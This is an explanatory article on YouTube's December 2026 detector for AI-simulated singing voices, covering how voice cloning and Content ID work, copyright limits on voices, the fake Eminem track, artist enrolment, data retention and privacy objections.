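# YouTube's detection of AI-simulated singing voices

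## What YouTube announced and how singing voices are copied

Vocal likeness detection searches YouTube for AI-generated content that simulates a particular artist's singing voice. Waleed Diab, YouTube's global head of recorded music business development, announced it on 4 December 2026. Artists and their representatives can use it if the artist has opted in. Diab (2026) wrote in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that the search runs automatically and that the artist can request removal of a match or leave it up. *YouTube Cuts AI Music Royalties, Adds Voice Clone Detector* (Houghton, 2026) reports that a label or administrator can receive alerts on an artist's behalf. Nobody can yet earn money from an imitation by claiming it through the tool. YouTube was only "starting to roll out" the tool that day, so most singers could not assume they had access.

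In September 2024, more than two years before the December tool, YouTube disclosed that it was working on "synthetic-singing identification technology". Martina (2024) reported in *YouTube develops AI voice and likeness detection tools* that the company meant to build it into Content ID, its system for matching uploads against copyrighted recordings and videos. YouTube first launched face likeness detection, in October 2025, which finds videos where AI appears to have made or altered an enrolled person's face. Macdonald (2026) reported in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* that YouTube added voice in September 2026 as an extra layer, intended to make matches more accurate. Diab presented the December tool as a new addition to the likeness detection tools. YouTube has not explained how much of it, if any, comes from the 2024 project.

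Diab also called the technology "industry-first", but Pex, which sells content identification, already advertises software that recognises singers in AI-generated music and describes it in its *R&D spotlight*. YouTube's tool may still be the first of its kind that a large video platform runs on its own uploads and offers directly to artists.

YouTube also announced that it is excluding tracks it classes as made entirely by AI from the money it pays out of YouTube Music and YouTube Premium subscriptions. It is also reducing the spread of low-quality AI music through its recommendations.

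Those measures depend on how a track was made and whether it is any good, while the voice tool depends on whom it sounds like, so they often give different results for the same track. GeekRadar's *YouTube is cutting fully AI-generated music out of subscription payouts* (2026) gives two examples. A generated instrumental can lose its subscription money without imitating anyone's voice, since it has no singer. A partly AI-generated song stays in the subscription pool, but it may contain a recognisable copy of an artist's voice that the artist wants taken down.

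### How software copies a singing voice

An AI vocal imitation is singing that AI has produced or altered so that it sounds like a particular real artist. One way to make it is singing voice conversion, which keeps the melody, words and timing of one performance and replaces the singer's voice with another's. Somebody who wants a famous singer to appear to perform a song would go about it roughly like this:

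1. Get a source performance. The person sings the song, or takes another singer's recording of it. This performance fixes the tune, the words and the timing, and a good deal of the delivery as well: where the singer breathes, slides up to a note or falls behind the beat.
2. Separate the vocal. If the source has instruments on it, software splits the recording into a vocal track and a backing track. Drums or echo that remain in the vocal tend to come out of the next step as noise.
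3. Convert the vocal, using a model trained on recordings of the target artist. Out comes the same performance in the artist's voice.
4. Make a new mix. The person lays the converted vocal over the old backing track, or over a new one, and adds the usual reverb and compression so that the two sit together.

Most of the work is in training the model, which happens before step 3. Software takes vocals by the target artist and reduces each short stretch to two descriptions: the speech sounds, with as little trace as possible of who is singing, and the pitch from moment to moment. The model learns to rebuild the original audio from these descriptions. They leave out the timbre, the colour of the voice, so the model has to supply it, and because all the examples come from one artist, it learns that artist's timbre. The user can then feed in the speech sounds and pitch of another singer, and the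 model will render them in the artist's voice.

The finished vocal therefore has the artist's timbre but mostly the source singer's phrasing. This is why a source singer who can already do a fair impression of the artist gets a more convincing result.

Training material is easy to find because recording artists' catalogues are public. AI models can now clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, according to Binghamton University's *Deepfake songs are exploding. This tool shuts them down* (2026). Such systems typically start from a general model trained on many voices and use the short clip to steer it toward the target voice. People have made imitations of hundreds of artists, not all of them stars. The university's researchers, working with the startup Cauth AI, have built a safeguard that protects music against cloning.

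Song generators do not need a source performance. The user types a description of the music, sometimes with lyrics, and a model trained on many recordings produces a whole track with vocals and instruments. Suno is one such service, and Google, which owns YouTube, has its own generator, Lyria. The generated voice does not have to resemble any real singer's, but it can resemble an artist's voice when the model was trained on that artist's recordings and the prompt steers it towards them.

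A service can also offer the resemblance on purpose, as YouTube did with Dream Track, an experiment it opened to a select group of US creators in 2023. Dream Track turned a prompt into a song in a particular artist's style, with lyrics, a backing track and a synthetic voice, according to BTW Media's *YouTube tests AI tool that mimics famous singers with select creators*. A user can also combine the two methods by generating a song, separating out its anonymous vocal and converting that vocal into a chosen artist's voice, without anyone singing.

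How much of the result is new audio depends on what its maker kept. Pex distinguishes three products, which differ as follows.

| Product | Melody and words | Backing | Vocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known recording with the voice swapped | Existing song | Existing recording | New audio |
| AI cover of a known song | Existing song | Usually new audio | New audio |
| New song in an imitated voice | New | New audio | New audio |

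The last column is the same in every row. The imitated artist never sang the vocal, so no record company has an original of it in its archive. A system built to find copies can recognise a voice swap when the backing track contains part of an existing recording, but a new song in an imitated voice has no such recording to match.

### The fake Eminem song

A track that spread on YouTube in September 2026, three months before the announcement, seems to belong to that last group. It was almost 12 minutes long and was released as "I'm Back" under the name of the rapper Eminem, who had nothing to do with it. Eminem has a real song with the same title, from 2000.

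Tangermann (2026) wrote about the fake Eminem song on 8 September, roughly a week after the upload, in *Someone AI-Generated a Completely Fake Eminem Song and It's Going Viral*. By then it had well over 100,000 views. It appeared near the top of YouTube's search results for "Eminem", above genuine hits such as "Superman" and "Shake That" and the real "I'm Back".

The video did not carry YouTube's AI label, and nothing in its title indicated that the song was not a real release. The uploader had put a disclaimer in the description, where few people look, calling the video a fan-made project "created for entertainment purposes only". The wording Tangermann quoted does not mention AI. The uploader had also given an email address for copyright matters.

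Tangermann thought the low-quality beat and "plasticky" vocal showed that the track was an imitation. Many commenters disagreed or never considered the question. One called the song fire and Eminem the greatest, and another was proud of the rapper for not giving up. A few comments can't show how many of the 100,000 believed they were hearing Eminem, but the imitation was good enough for some fans. The track was still online when Tangermann wrote, and it is unclear whether YouTube or the uploader has since removed it.

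If vocal likeness detection had existed and Eminem had enrolled, it might have alerted him to the upload within days. But the tool may not cover rap, because Diab wrote throughout about singing voices and YouTube has not specified whether those include rapped vocals. The choice of Daddy Yankee to endorse the tool suggests that they do, since the Puerto Rican star raps at least as much as he sings.

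### Reactions to the announcement

YouTube selected the three endorsements in its announcement, and they should be read with that in mind. In one, Daddy Yankee described his voice as the product of decades of work and sacrifice, and welcomed tools that let artists "keep control over what is truly theirs". In another, Jonathan Strauss, who runs the music company Create Music Group, praised YouTube's care in dealing with its partners but did not mention the voice tool.

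Michael Nash, chief digital officer of Universal Music Group, wrote that the voice tool would help artists who opt in to flag "deceptive imitations of their singing voices for removal". That is narrower than Diab's description, which covers any AI-generated content that simulates a participating artist's voice. An openly labelled parody, for example, could fit Diab's description but not Nash's, because it deceives nobody. Nash's fuller statement, which appears in Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026), shows that Universal was more enthusiastic about the payout rule, which he called a "very meaningful step", than about the voice tool.

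Universal and its competitors have money at stake in that rule. Houghton reports that all three major label groups praised the announcement after lobbying to exclude fully AI tracks from subscription pools. Their approval is good evidence that YouTube gave them something they wanted, but not that the voice detector works, and none of the published endorsements includes data on its performance.

Journalists were less enthusiastic, though they too wrote more about royalties than about voices. William Hughes, in The A.V. Club's *YouTube is reportedly about to demonetize AI-generated music*, considered the package milder than what YouTube's rivals had done, since Bandcamp had banned AI music in January 2026 and Tidal had announced a ban in November. He still thought cutting off revenue was a good start. He expected the voice tool to relieve the major labels, and was somewhat sarcastic about their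 own interest in profiting from AI. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, expected arguments over where YouTube draws the line on the use of AI.

On bans, Diab told Axios, "Our philosophy is not to de-platform or remove content entirely" (Flynn, 2026, *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*). He argued that YouTube grew by hosting its users' uploads and is reluctant to exclude whole categories that might find an audience. Google's interest in Lyria also weighs against a ban, and Diab said explicitly that musicians who use it to assist their work should keep earning. There is a practical reason for restraint too, according to KBY Technologies' *YouTube Excludes Fully AI Music From Subscription Payouts*. Under a ban, every detection error takes down a legitimate track, whereas a label or payout rule leaves the track available. Vocal likeness detection falls between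 a ban and these milder measures, because a match alone removes nothing, but an artist who trusts a wrong match may request a removal.

GeekRadar made the most useful point about the voice tool, that a singer needs enough evidence to judge whether a match is right. The first days' coverage hardly included performers' unions and independent musicians, who would be well placed to press that point.

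### What YouTube has not disclosed

YouTube has published no accuracy figures for vocal likeness detection, so it is not publicly known how often the tool reports an imitation where there is none or misses a real one. The company has not disclosed how many artists have enrolled. Daddy Yankee endorsed the tool but did not say in his endorsement that he uses it. YouTube has also not named the countries where the tool is available or given a date by which every eligible artist will have access.

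YouTube has also given no estimate of how much of the AI music on its site imitates real singers. Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube says AI music was 'pulling money away from human artists'* that Diab told the Financial Times YouTube had seen "a huge influx" of low-effort music, but declined to say how much AI music the site carries.

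## How the voice tool differs from Content ID

Vocal likeness detection resembles Content ID, which YouTube has offered to rights holders since 2007. In both systems, software scans uploads and reports matches, and somebody with an interest in the match has a say in what happens to the video. The systems differ in what they search for. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube extends deepfake detection tool access to celebrities and talent agencies* quotes YouTube's help page for face likeness detection, which says the scan searches for a person's likeness "rather than copyrighted content". A label owns its recordings and can give YouTube copies to search for, but nobody owns a copyright in an artist's voice, and there is no master copy of it to provide.

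### How Content ID works

1. A rights holder, such as a record label or a film studio, sends YouTube a reference file. This is a copy of the recording or video, with information about who owns it.
2. YouTube's software computes a fingerprint from the file, which is a compact description of that one recording.
3. Someone uploads a video. The software computes a fingerprint of the upload too and compares it with the database piece by piece, so a short stretch of a song can be enough for a match.
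4. If there is a match, Content ID places a claim on the video and applies a policy that the rights holder chose beforehand. "Block" stops people from watching the video. "Monetise" runs advertising on it and pays the rights holder, who sometimes shares the money with the uploader. "Track" leaves the video alone and gives the rights holder its viewing statistics.

The policy can vary by country (PPC Land, 2026), so one video can earn money for a label in France while being blocked in Japan. Different companies can also claim different segments of the same video. Rights holders cannot choose the policy for Shorts (short vertical videos) of one to three minutes, because YouTube blocks any that have an active claim, even if the rights holder only wanted to track them.

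Content ID puts uncertain claims in a queue instead of making them automatically, according to YouTube's copyright transparency report for the first half of 2021. In the same report, YouTube warned that reference files with wrong or conflicting ownership data cause trouble among the companies that use the system, which is one reason it restricts access to Content ID.

YouTube has not published exactly how it computes a fingerprint, but the method behind the music-recognition app Shazam gives a good idea of how fingerprinting works. Shazam charts which frequencies are loud at each moment, keeps only the strongest peaks and stores the distances between them. Those distances still match despite compression, background chatter or a bad phone microphone. But if a singer records the same song again the next day with the same band, the peaks fall in slightly different places and the old fingerprint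 no longer matches.

An AI vocal is in effect a new performance, so no reference file contains it. A better imitation will fool more listeners, but its spectral peaks still won't match those of an old recording. Detecting an AI vocal requires software that compares voices instead of recordings, usually through voice embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the singer is the same.

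Content ID also has a melody match, which helps music publishers find cover versions of their songs. It can catch an AI cover of a known song, but it identifies the tune, not the singer.

### Claims, disputes and payments

Rights holders made 2,502,941,368 claims through Content ID in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which draws on YouTube's transparency report. These claims made up 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. They came from only 4,454 rights holders, out of 7,626 with access, while 295,531 rights holders sent removal requests through YouTube's ordinary web form. Most independent singers have no direct access to Content ID.

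Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of the 2025 claims, or 0.51%. A dispute goes first to the company that made the claim, which has 30 days to answer. Uploaders won 67.42% of their disputes, down from 70% in 2024. When a claimant rejected a dispute, the uploader could appeal, and 75% of appeals succeeded. In 10,698 cases neither side gave way, so YouTube restored the video, and the rights holder's remaining option was to sue. Fewer than 1% of those cases led to a lawsuit.

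On these figures, uploaders won disputes over about 8.7 million claims, or roughly one in every 290. The real error rate could be lower, because a victory doesn't always mean that the claim was wrong. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, which covers the second half of 2023, explains that a dispute also ends in the uploader's favour if the claimant releases the claim or fails to respond in time. Some uploaders must also have left wrong claims undisputed because they never noticed them or did not think the video was worth the trouble, so the rate could instead be higher.

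Rights holders chose to monetise more than 90% of claims in 2025. By December 2024 they had received a total of over $12 billion in advertising revenue through Content ID, up from over $9 billion two years earlier. That suggests roughly $1.5 billion a year across film, television and music. YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in royalties in the year to June 2025, according to a Financial Times figure that Constantin cites, so Content ID brings in a useful but fairly small part of what music earns on YouTube.

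### Why copyright does not cover a voice

A better fingerprint would not have solved the legal problem. A recorded song has two copyrights. One covers the composition (the melody and words) and usually belongs to the songwriters or their publisher. The other covers the sound recording and usually belongs to a record label.

US copyright law protects works fixed in a lasting form, such as a score or a recording, but not a singer's voice. In 1988, a federal appeals court held that a voice is not copyrightable because its sounds are not fixed. The singer Bette Midler had sued over a Ford advertisement that used a soundalike. Her claim still succeeded on the basis of publicity rights, which concern the commercial use of a person's identity.

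Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act permits soundalike recordings. The owner of a recording can stop other people from copying its actual sounds, but not from making a new recording that consists entirely of independently recorded sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate those in the copyrighted sound recording". The House committee report on the 1976 Act explained that this holds even when a performer deliberately tries to reproduce another's performance as exactly as possible. Congress presumably had human imitators in mind, but the wording does not limit the rule to them. A label could still argue that a model trained on an artist's recordings does not produce its sounds independently.

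A short sample of a real recording is enough to give its owner a copyright claim against a song with AI-simulated vocals. In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a new song with AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd. Universal Music Group got it removed from YouTube with a copyright notice about a sample of the producer Metro Boomin's spoken tag. Without the tag, Universal would have had a much weaker copyright case against the upload.

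Labels can also sue the companies that train the models. All three major label groups sued the song generators Suno and Udio in June 2024, as SiliconANGLE's *YouTube works to address AI-generated content management for creators with new tools* (2024) noted. The labels accused the companies of copying recordings on a huge scale to train their models. That is a separate question from whether a particular song on YouTube infringes copyright, and a fingerprint of the finished song can't show what the model was trained on.

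### An AI cover and two variations on it

Suppose someone converts the vocal on singer B's hit into singer A's voice and lays it over B's original backing track. B's label has supplied a reference file for the hit, and A has enrolled in vocal likeness detection. The table shows what each system could find in this cover, and how that changes if the uploader uses a new backing track or writes a new song.

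| Upload | Content ID could match | Who could claim copyright | The voice tool could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's voice, B's song, B's backing track | B's recording and the melody | B's label, for the recording; the publisher, for the composition | A's voice |
| A's voice, B's song, new backing track | The melody | The publisher, for the composition | A's voice |
| A's voice, original song, new backing track | Nothing | Neither A's label nor B's | A's voice |

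Content ID should find the cover easily as long as it keeps B's backing track, because the reference file contains the same instrumental recording. B's label can then block, monetise or track the video. Section 114(b) does not protect the uploader, because the backing track is a copy rather than an imitation. A's label has no copyright claim, since the upload contains nothing the label recorded. Singer A can act through the voice tool on the ground of likeness, which YouTube treats as a privacy matter. The tool does not help singer B, because the conversion removed B's voice.

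B's label might prefer to monetise the cover, as rights holders usually do, while A wants it removed. If YouTube blocks the video at A's request, the label loses that income because, as PPC Land points out, content blocked over a likeness earns nothing for anyone.

With a new backing track, little or nothing in the upload matches the fingerprint of B's recording. B's label might still argue that the vocal derives from its recording, because it keeps B's timing and slides. The uploader could answer that the software discarded B's sounds and generated new ones, which section 114(b) allows. The publisher is in a stronger position, because the upload still uses the melody and words of the song it owns.

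If the song is also original, only A has an obvious complaint. The fake Eminem track seems to be such a case. If everything on the track was new, the copyright contact its uploader gave would have been little use to Eminem.

The voice tool could in principle find all three uploads if A has enrolled and the software can recognise A's voice through the mix. But YouTube describes the tool as a search for AI-generated content, and even a convincing human impersonation of the same part would fall outside that description.

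### How the plan changed between 2023 and 2026

YouTube first promised to deal with imitated voices in November 2023, several months after "Heart on My Sleeve". It said in *Our approach to responsible AI innovation* that its music partners would be able to request removal of AI-generated music that mimics an artist's "unique singing or rapping voice". Labels and distributors whose artists were taking part in YouTube's early AI music experiments would get access first, and others would follow. In judging each request, YouTube would consider, among other factors, whether the upload was news reporting, analysis or critique of the synthetic vocals.

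That promise explicitly included rap, whereas the December 2026 announcement mentions only singing. The promise also involved no detector, so a label first had to find the imitation on its own. In July 2024 YouTube changed its privacy rules to let anyone request the removal of realistic AI content that looks or sounds like them.

In September 2024, YouTube announced its synthetic-singing technology for Content ID. According to YouTube's *New tools to protect creators and artists*, partners would use it to "automatically detect and manage" imitations of their singing voices, and a pilot would start early in 2025. YouTube described face detection in the same post as a separate technology, still in development.

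In Content ID, "manage" covers taking a video's advertising revenue as well as blocking the video. SiliconANGLE read YouTube's use of the word that way and wrote that the revenue from an imitation could go to the rights holder, as if the uploader had copied a recording. YouTube's post did not explicitly promise this.

There seems to be no public account of how the pilot went. YouTube has published no results, and it is unclear which labels took part or whether the pilot happened on schedule.

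The face tool made more visible progress. In December 2024 YouTube announced a partnership with Creative Artists Agency, which represents actors, athletes and many musicians. According to YouTube's *Partnering with Creative Artists Agency*, some of the agency's clients would test and give feedback on early technology for finding AI versions of themselves, including their faces. The face tool launched in October 2025, and YouTube opened it to talent agencies and the celebrities they represent in April 2026. At that time, YouTube wrote on its help page that the tool matched only faces and that it hoped to add audio "in the near future".

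In September 2026 Macdonald reported that YouTube had added voice to likeness detection, while Stout, in *Made on YouTube 2026*, listed it among the features that would come later. Both could be right if YouTube announced the feature that month and released it afterwards. The singing tool followed in December as part of likeness detection, not Content ID.

YouTube has not said publicly why it moved the singing tool out of Content ID. A likely reason is legal, since a Content ID claim depends on ownership of a reference file, and an imitation on a new song copies no such file. Access may be another reason, because YouTube limits Content ID to a few thousand companies but had opened likeness detection to all eligible creators aged 18 and over by May 2026. YouTube may also have been reluctant to let a new kind of detector trigger automatic blocks and payments, as a Content ID match does. These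 are inferences, and the pilot may have revealed some other problem that YouTube has not disclosed.

The December tool gives artists a larger role than YouTube's plans of 2023 and 2024 did. Those plans gave control of removal requests and detection to YouTube's music partners, mainly labels and distributors. The tool leaves the main decisions to the artist, even if representatives do much of the work.

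### Whether artists should earn from imitations

The main practical difference from Content ID is that the voice tool doesn't let its users collect advertising revenue from the videos it finds. With Content ID, a label that finds its recording in someone else's video can leave the video up and collect that revenue. Rights holders choose this option for nine out of ten Content ID claims.

Diab told Flynn that YouTube had to start with "control and choice", which "may lead to future opportunities". He made no promises, but his announcement also suggests that payment could follow, since it praised Content ID for turning one of the music industry's biggest worries into a new way to get paid.

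There is a good case for following Content ID's example, because some artists don't mind imitations as long as they get a share of the money. In 2023 the singer Grimes invited people to use an AI version of her voice and offered to split the royalties from any successful song equally. Under the present tool, such an artist can leave a fan's song up but gets nothing from it through YouTube, even if the video earns advertising money for the uploader.

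Removal also has to be repeated as new imitations appear. By March 2026, Sony Music had asked streaming platforms to take down more than 135,000 songs that it said used AI to impersonate its artists. By October, the figure had passed 260,000, according to Qué!'s *Sony exige retirar más de 260.000 canciones con IA que clonan voces* (2026). If artists could redirect the money from an imitation, that would remove much of the motive for making it, and they could save removal requests for the uploads that bother them most.

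However, advertising revenue may be poor compensation for the damage. Dennis Kooker, a senior executive at Sony Music, told the BBC that deepfakes do "direct commercial harm" to recording artists, and that the worst can spoil a release campaign or tarnish an artist's reputation. A share of the income from one fake song would hardly make up for a failed album launch. Artists may also object to the lyrics a fake makes them appear to sing, however much they are paid.

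Payment would also make mistakes more expensive. If the software matches a star's voice to a human singer who merely sounds similar, the star currently gains no money and has little reason to pursue the match. If matches earned money, the star would have a reason to claim doubtful ones, and the other singer could lose income from their own performance. Labels might also have mixed motives, since a label that shared in the revenue could prefer to keep a popular imitation online when the artist wanted it removed.

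Starting with removal therefore seems sensible, at least until YouTube publishes evidence of how often the tool is wrong. Later, YouTube could limit the danger from wrong matches by paying only for those the artist has confirmed, and by holding the money while an uploader disputes a match, as it already does with advertising revenue during copyright disputes.

Deciding how much to pay would be harder. B's label and the publisher may already have claims on the advertising revenue from the AI cover of B's song. Any share for singer A would have to come out of theirs, the uploader's or YouTube's. Copyright law provides no basis for setting the size of that share because it gives A no right in the voice. YouTube would have to negotiate a rate with labels and publishers that stand to lose revenue.

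## How an artist enrols and what data YouTube keeps

Vocal likeness detection requires the artist's agreement, whereas Content ID requires a recording from a rights holder before it can search. Diab disclosed little about how an artist gives that agreement, and YouTube does not seem to have published enrolment instructions for singing voices. Diab's announcement links to the help page for the face tool, which in April 2026 covered only faces. The steps on that page are the best available guide to how a singer will enrol, but YouTube may have changed any of them for the new tool.

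### The enrolment steps

Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, described much the same procedure in mid-November, three weeks before YouTube announced the singing tool. It goes as follows.

1. **Check eligibility.** The help page sets a minimum age of "over 18", although coverage of the tool's expansion in May 2026 gives it as 18 or older. Some countries do not have the face tool at all. YouTube has published no age limit for singing. If the face tool's limit carries over, a 16-year-old pop singer cannot enrol, and the page offers no way for a parent to do it instead.
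2. **Have the right role on a channel.** Only a channel's owner or a manager can set up face detection. YouTube has not confirmed this for singing.
3. **Open the menu.** In YouTube Studio, the dashboard for running a channel, the person selects "Content detection", then "Likeness", then "Start now". This required a computer in April, but Stout reported in October that enrolment by phone was coming. Diab did not specify where singers should go.
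4. **Agree to biometric processing.** The person consents to YouTube using biometric technology, which measures physical traits such as a face or voice, to search for their likeness. For singing, YouTube has confirmed that artists must opt in but has not published what they agree to.
5. **Prove who they are.** The person submits a government-issued photo ID and a short selfie video, which they record on a phone after scanning a QR code. The video also gives the software a face to search for. YouTube has not confirmed either requirement for singing.
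6. **Wait.** Verification can take up to five days and ends with a confirmation email. YouTube has given no waiting time for singers.

The identity check seems the most likely of these to carry over. Without it, someone could enrol as a famous singer and request the removal of other people's videos.

Artists may benefit from enrolling early. The face tool searches each new upload once and doesn't go back through older videos. If the singing tool works the same way, Eminem would not find September's fake song by enrolling in December. Diab wrote that the tool "automatically scans YouTube", but it's unclear whether that includes old uploads.

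### Where the voice sample comes from

YouTube prepared for voice detection months before it announced the singing tool. By April 2026, it was telling people who enrolled in its face tool that it would process "audio data from your content on YouTube" and might ask for a voice reference later. A single consent agreement covered both face and audio, so under the published wording a person could not accept one and refuse the other.

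An artist who enrolled their face that spring may therefore already have agreed to some processing of their voice. It is unclear whether YouTube relies on that agreement to analyse singing or asks artists again. Asking again would be fairer, since the April wording did not mention singing.

A singer's existing uploads are a promising source for a voice template, the stored description of a voice that software compares with uploaded videos. A catalogue can hold hours of singing, in more keys and moods than a singer would record when enrolling. But songs also contain duet partners, backing singers and samples, so YouTube would first have to pick out the singer's voice.

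Channel ownership could be another problem. The help page refers to videos that the enrolled person uploads, but many singers' best-known recordings are on channels run by their labels. YouTube has not explained whether it can build an artist's template from those recordings or whether the label would have to agree. Recording a new voice reference would avoid the question, though a minute of singing into a phone would capture less of the artist's range.

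### Who can act for an artist

Under the face tool's rules, owners, managers, editors and "limited" editors of the enrolled person's channel can all review matches and file removal requests on that person's behalf. YouTube treats anyone in these roles as an authorised representative and asks for no further verification. A label employee who is an editor on a singer's channel could therefore file a request, and the published rules don't require the singer's approval.

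That helps a star who has no time to look through matches, but it fits less well with Diab's description of the singing tool, in which the artist chooses whether to request removal. A label may want to remove an imitation that the singer finds funny. Unless YouTube has added an approval step for singing, artists who want to make the final decision should agree on this with their representatives and check who has access to their channel.

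Music Business Worldwide reported that celebrities represented by talent agencies and management companies can enrol in the face tool without a YouTube channel. YouTube's help page covers only enrolment with a channel, so agencies must have another route.

Distributors, the companies that deliver independent artists' music to streaming services, have also helped spread the face tool. EmuBands' *YouTube Likeness Detection Tool (Beta)* announced access for the distributor's artists who have an Official Artist Channel, which brings an artist's videos and releases together. Revelator, another distributor, says each artist manages the feature individually, so a distributor with thousands of artists probably can't enrol them all at once.

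Neither Flynn nor Houghton explained how YouTube checks that a company using the singing tool represents the singer. Uploaders will, however, be able to see who filed the likeness claim behind a restriction. According to PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026), YouTube is adding the claimant's name to the video's details page, next to the name of the person whose likeness it detected.

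### Bands, new artists and estates

Each band member who appears on camera and wants protection enrols in the face tool separately, even when they all share one Official Artist Channel, according to *YouTube Likeness Detection* (2026), which the distributor Symphonic wrote for its artists. If members also share one Google account, the others may fail verification after the first completes Google's payment checks, because Google ties the account to that person. YouTube advises adding each member as a channel manager under their own Google account, with a payment profile that matches their ID.

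A vocal group would presumably need one enrolment per singer as well, but YouTube has published no rule on this. It also has not explained what happens if an AI track imitates three members and only one wants it removed. Enrolment may be hardest for former members. They can enrol their faces through their own channels, but the recordings of their singing may be on the band's channel, where they no longer have a role.

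It is also unclear whether a singer needs an Official Artist Channel. In January 2025, the conditions for getting one in YouTube's *Artist resources* included at least three official releases through a distributor or label, no policy violations, and a further tie to YouTube or one of its music partners. If the singing tool had the same conditions, a newcomer with two singles would not qualify.

The face tool is open to more people. Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026) reported that YouTube would count virtually any eligible user as a creator. Diab wrote about "artists" without defining the word, so an amateur who posts cover songs cannot yet tell whether they qualify for the singing-voice tool.

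YouTube has published no rule for the estates of dead singers. The face procedure can't work for them, because a dead person can't record a selfie video or give consent. An estate could usually supply enough audio, since it may have decades of recordings. But YouTube would need a way to verify who is entitled to act for the singer, and to decide what to do when the heirs disagree.

### What YouTube stores

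YouTube has published detailed data rules for the face tool, which the table summarises. It has published no separate rules for singing voices.

| Data | Use | How long YouTube keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie video | Verifying identity and finding the person's face; reviewers of removal requests may see a screenshot | Up to three years after the last sign-in |
| Full legal name | Filling in removal requests; labelling matches when several people share a channel | Up to three years after the last sign-in |
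| Likeness template | Comparing the person with new uploads | Up to three years after the last sign-in |
| Information from the government ID | Verifying identity | In the person's payments profile, where they can delete it |
| Scans of people who have not enrolled | Checking whether they match an enrolled person | YouTube discards them immediately |

The three-year limit runs from the last time the person signed into YouTube, so it never expires for someone who signs in every week. In practice, it mainly affects people who abandon their accounts.

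An enrolled person can leave at any time by turning the feature off in YouTube Studio. YouTube then deletes the selfie video, the name and the template, but it may take up to 24 hours to stop finding matches. The person also loses access to the list of videos YouTube has already found. The ID information stays in the payments profile until the person deletes it separately.

People who enrol can also tick an optional box that lets YouTube use their "face and voice templates" to improve its detection models. They can withdraw this consent later without leaving the tool, but YouTube has not explained whether withdrawal affects models it has already improved with their data. The mention of voice templates shows that YouTube was already planning for them in April.

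YouTube separately promises not to train Google's generative models on the data people provide for enrolment unless they consent.

### Privacy objections and YouTube's replies

Gulf News' *YouTube launches 'likeness-detection' to help creators fight AI impersonation* advised creators to consider the privacy and security implications before linking their face or voice data to the tool. Digital Watch's *YouTube’s 2026 strategy places AI at the heart of moderation and monetisation* described the biometric checks as expanding the platform's control over creators' identity and privacy. Artists have to give YouTube more personal data to deal with a problem on its own site.

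YouTube says the ID and video prevent fraudulent and abusive uses of the tool. I think that is a good reason to check identity once, but a weaker reason to keep the selfie video for years. YouTube also uses the video for face matching, but that would hardly help it find a song with no face on screen.

For a famous singer, the legal name and ID are probably more sensitive than the voice template, since anyone with the singer's albums could compute something similar to the template. This is particularly true for artists who perform under a pseudonym or behind a mask. YouTube automatically puts the legal name into removal requests, and its help page does not make clear whether the uploader sees it.

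Some artists will worry more about Google's own music generator, Lyria, because a company that sells synthetic music could use well-organised samples of famous voices. The promise about generative training covers only what people provide for enrolment. It doesn't cover the songs an artist has already put on YouTube, which would be far more useful for training a music generator than a selfie video. Refusing to enrol wouldn't protect those songs, so this worry is a better reason to ask Google about its training data than to stay out of the tool.

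People who never enrolled have a different complaint, which is that YouTube scans their faces without their permission. To find enrolled faces, the software has to scan every face in a new video, including children's. YouTube receives more than 20 million uploads a day, according to its chief executive, cited by Rijo (2026) in *YouTube creators in 35 markets to earn shopping commissions by year-end*. A singing tool would presumably have to measure the voices of many people who never enrolled in the same way.

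YouTube replies that it discards these scans immediately and that the technology cannot identify anyone who has not enrolled. It relies on consent for enrolled people and on "legitimate interests" for everyone else. Under European data protection law, legitimate interests allow a company to process personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned.

European law is stricter about biometric data that a company uses to identify somebody, and usually requires explicit consent. These rules cover the scan of a stranger's face only if scanning it, finding no match and deleting the result counts as identifying that person. YouTube's position is reasonable if it deletes the data as quickly as it claims, but outsiders have little means of checking.

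### How face detection spread

YouTube expanded access to the face tool in stages after announcing its partnership with Creative Artists Agency in December 2024. In April 2025 it named the first creators to test the tool, including MrBeast and the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee. Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) reports that on 16 September 2025 YouTube promised the tool to everyone in the YouTube Partner Program, through which channels earn money.

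The first wave of those creators got access on 21 October 2025. MacRumors (2025) reported that YouTube started with people who "may have the most immediate use for the tool" and planned to reach all monetised creators by January 2026. On the same day, YouTube began renaming the "Copyright" tab in YouTube Studio to "Content detection", because the tab now held likeness matches too.

On 10 March 2026, YouTube opened a pilot for government officials, political candidates and journalists. It would not disclose who was taking part, even when asked about President Trump, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). YouTube extended access to agencies and their clients on 21 April, and in May it began opening the tool to all adults, whether or not they were in the Partner Program.

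YouTube took about seven months to expand access from the first wave of creators to all adults. At that pace, the singing tool would be open to every adult artist around July 2027, but YouTube could move faster now that it has an enrolment system to reuse.

### What YouTube announced for voice in September 2026

YouTube presented its next plans for likeness detection on 23 September 2026 at Made on YouTube, its annual product event. Other reporters disagreed, as Macdonald and Stout did, on whether voice detection was already available. Qureshi wrote in *Made On YouTube 2026 Event Unveils Major AI Upgrades* (2026) that the expanded tool helped creators detect copies of both voice and face. El Destape's *Nuevas reglas en la cultura digital* (2026) described face and voice matching as part of a coming update for mobile devices.

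Stout gives the most specific account, reporting that YouTube promised to integrate speaking-voice detection later in 2026. Stout and Macdonald both say it is meant to make matches more accurate, so they are almost certainly describing the same feature and differ only on its timing.

The evidence supports Stout on timing. YouTube planned to release many of the features it presented that day in stages between September and 2027, which could explain why some reports described a plan as a launch. In mid-November Rijo still described likeness detection as a search for faces, and on 4 December Diab described the existing tool as one that artists use to find videos of their face.

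Some of the confusion may also come from YouTube's removal rules, which had covered AI copies of voices since 2024. The use of software to look for those copies was new.

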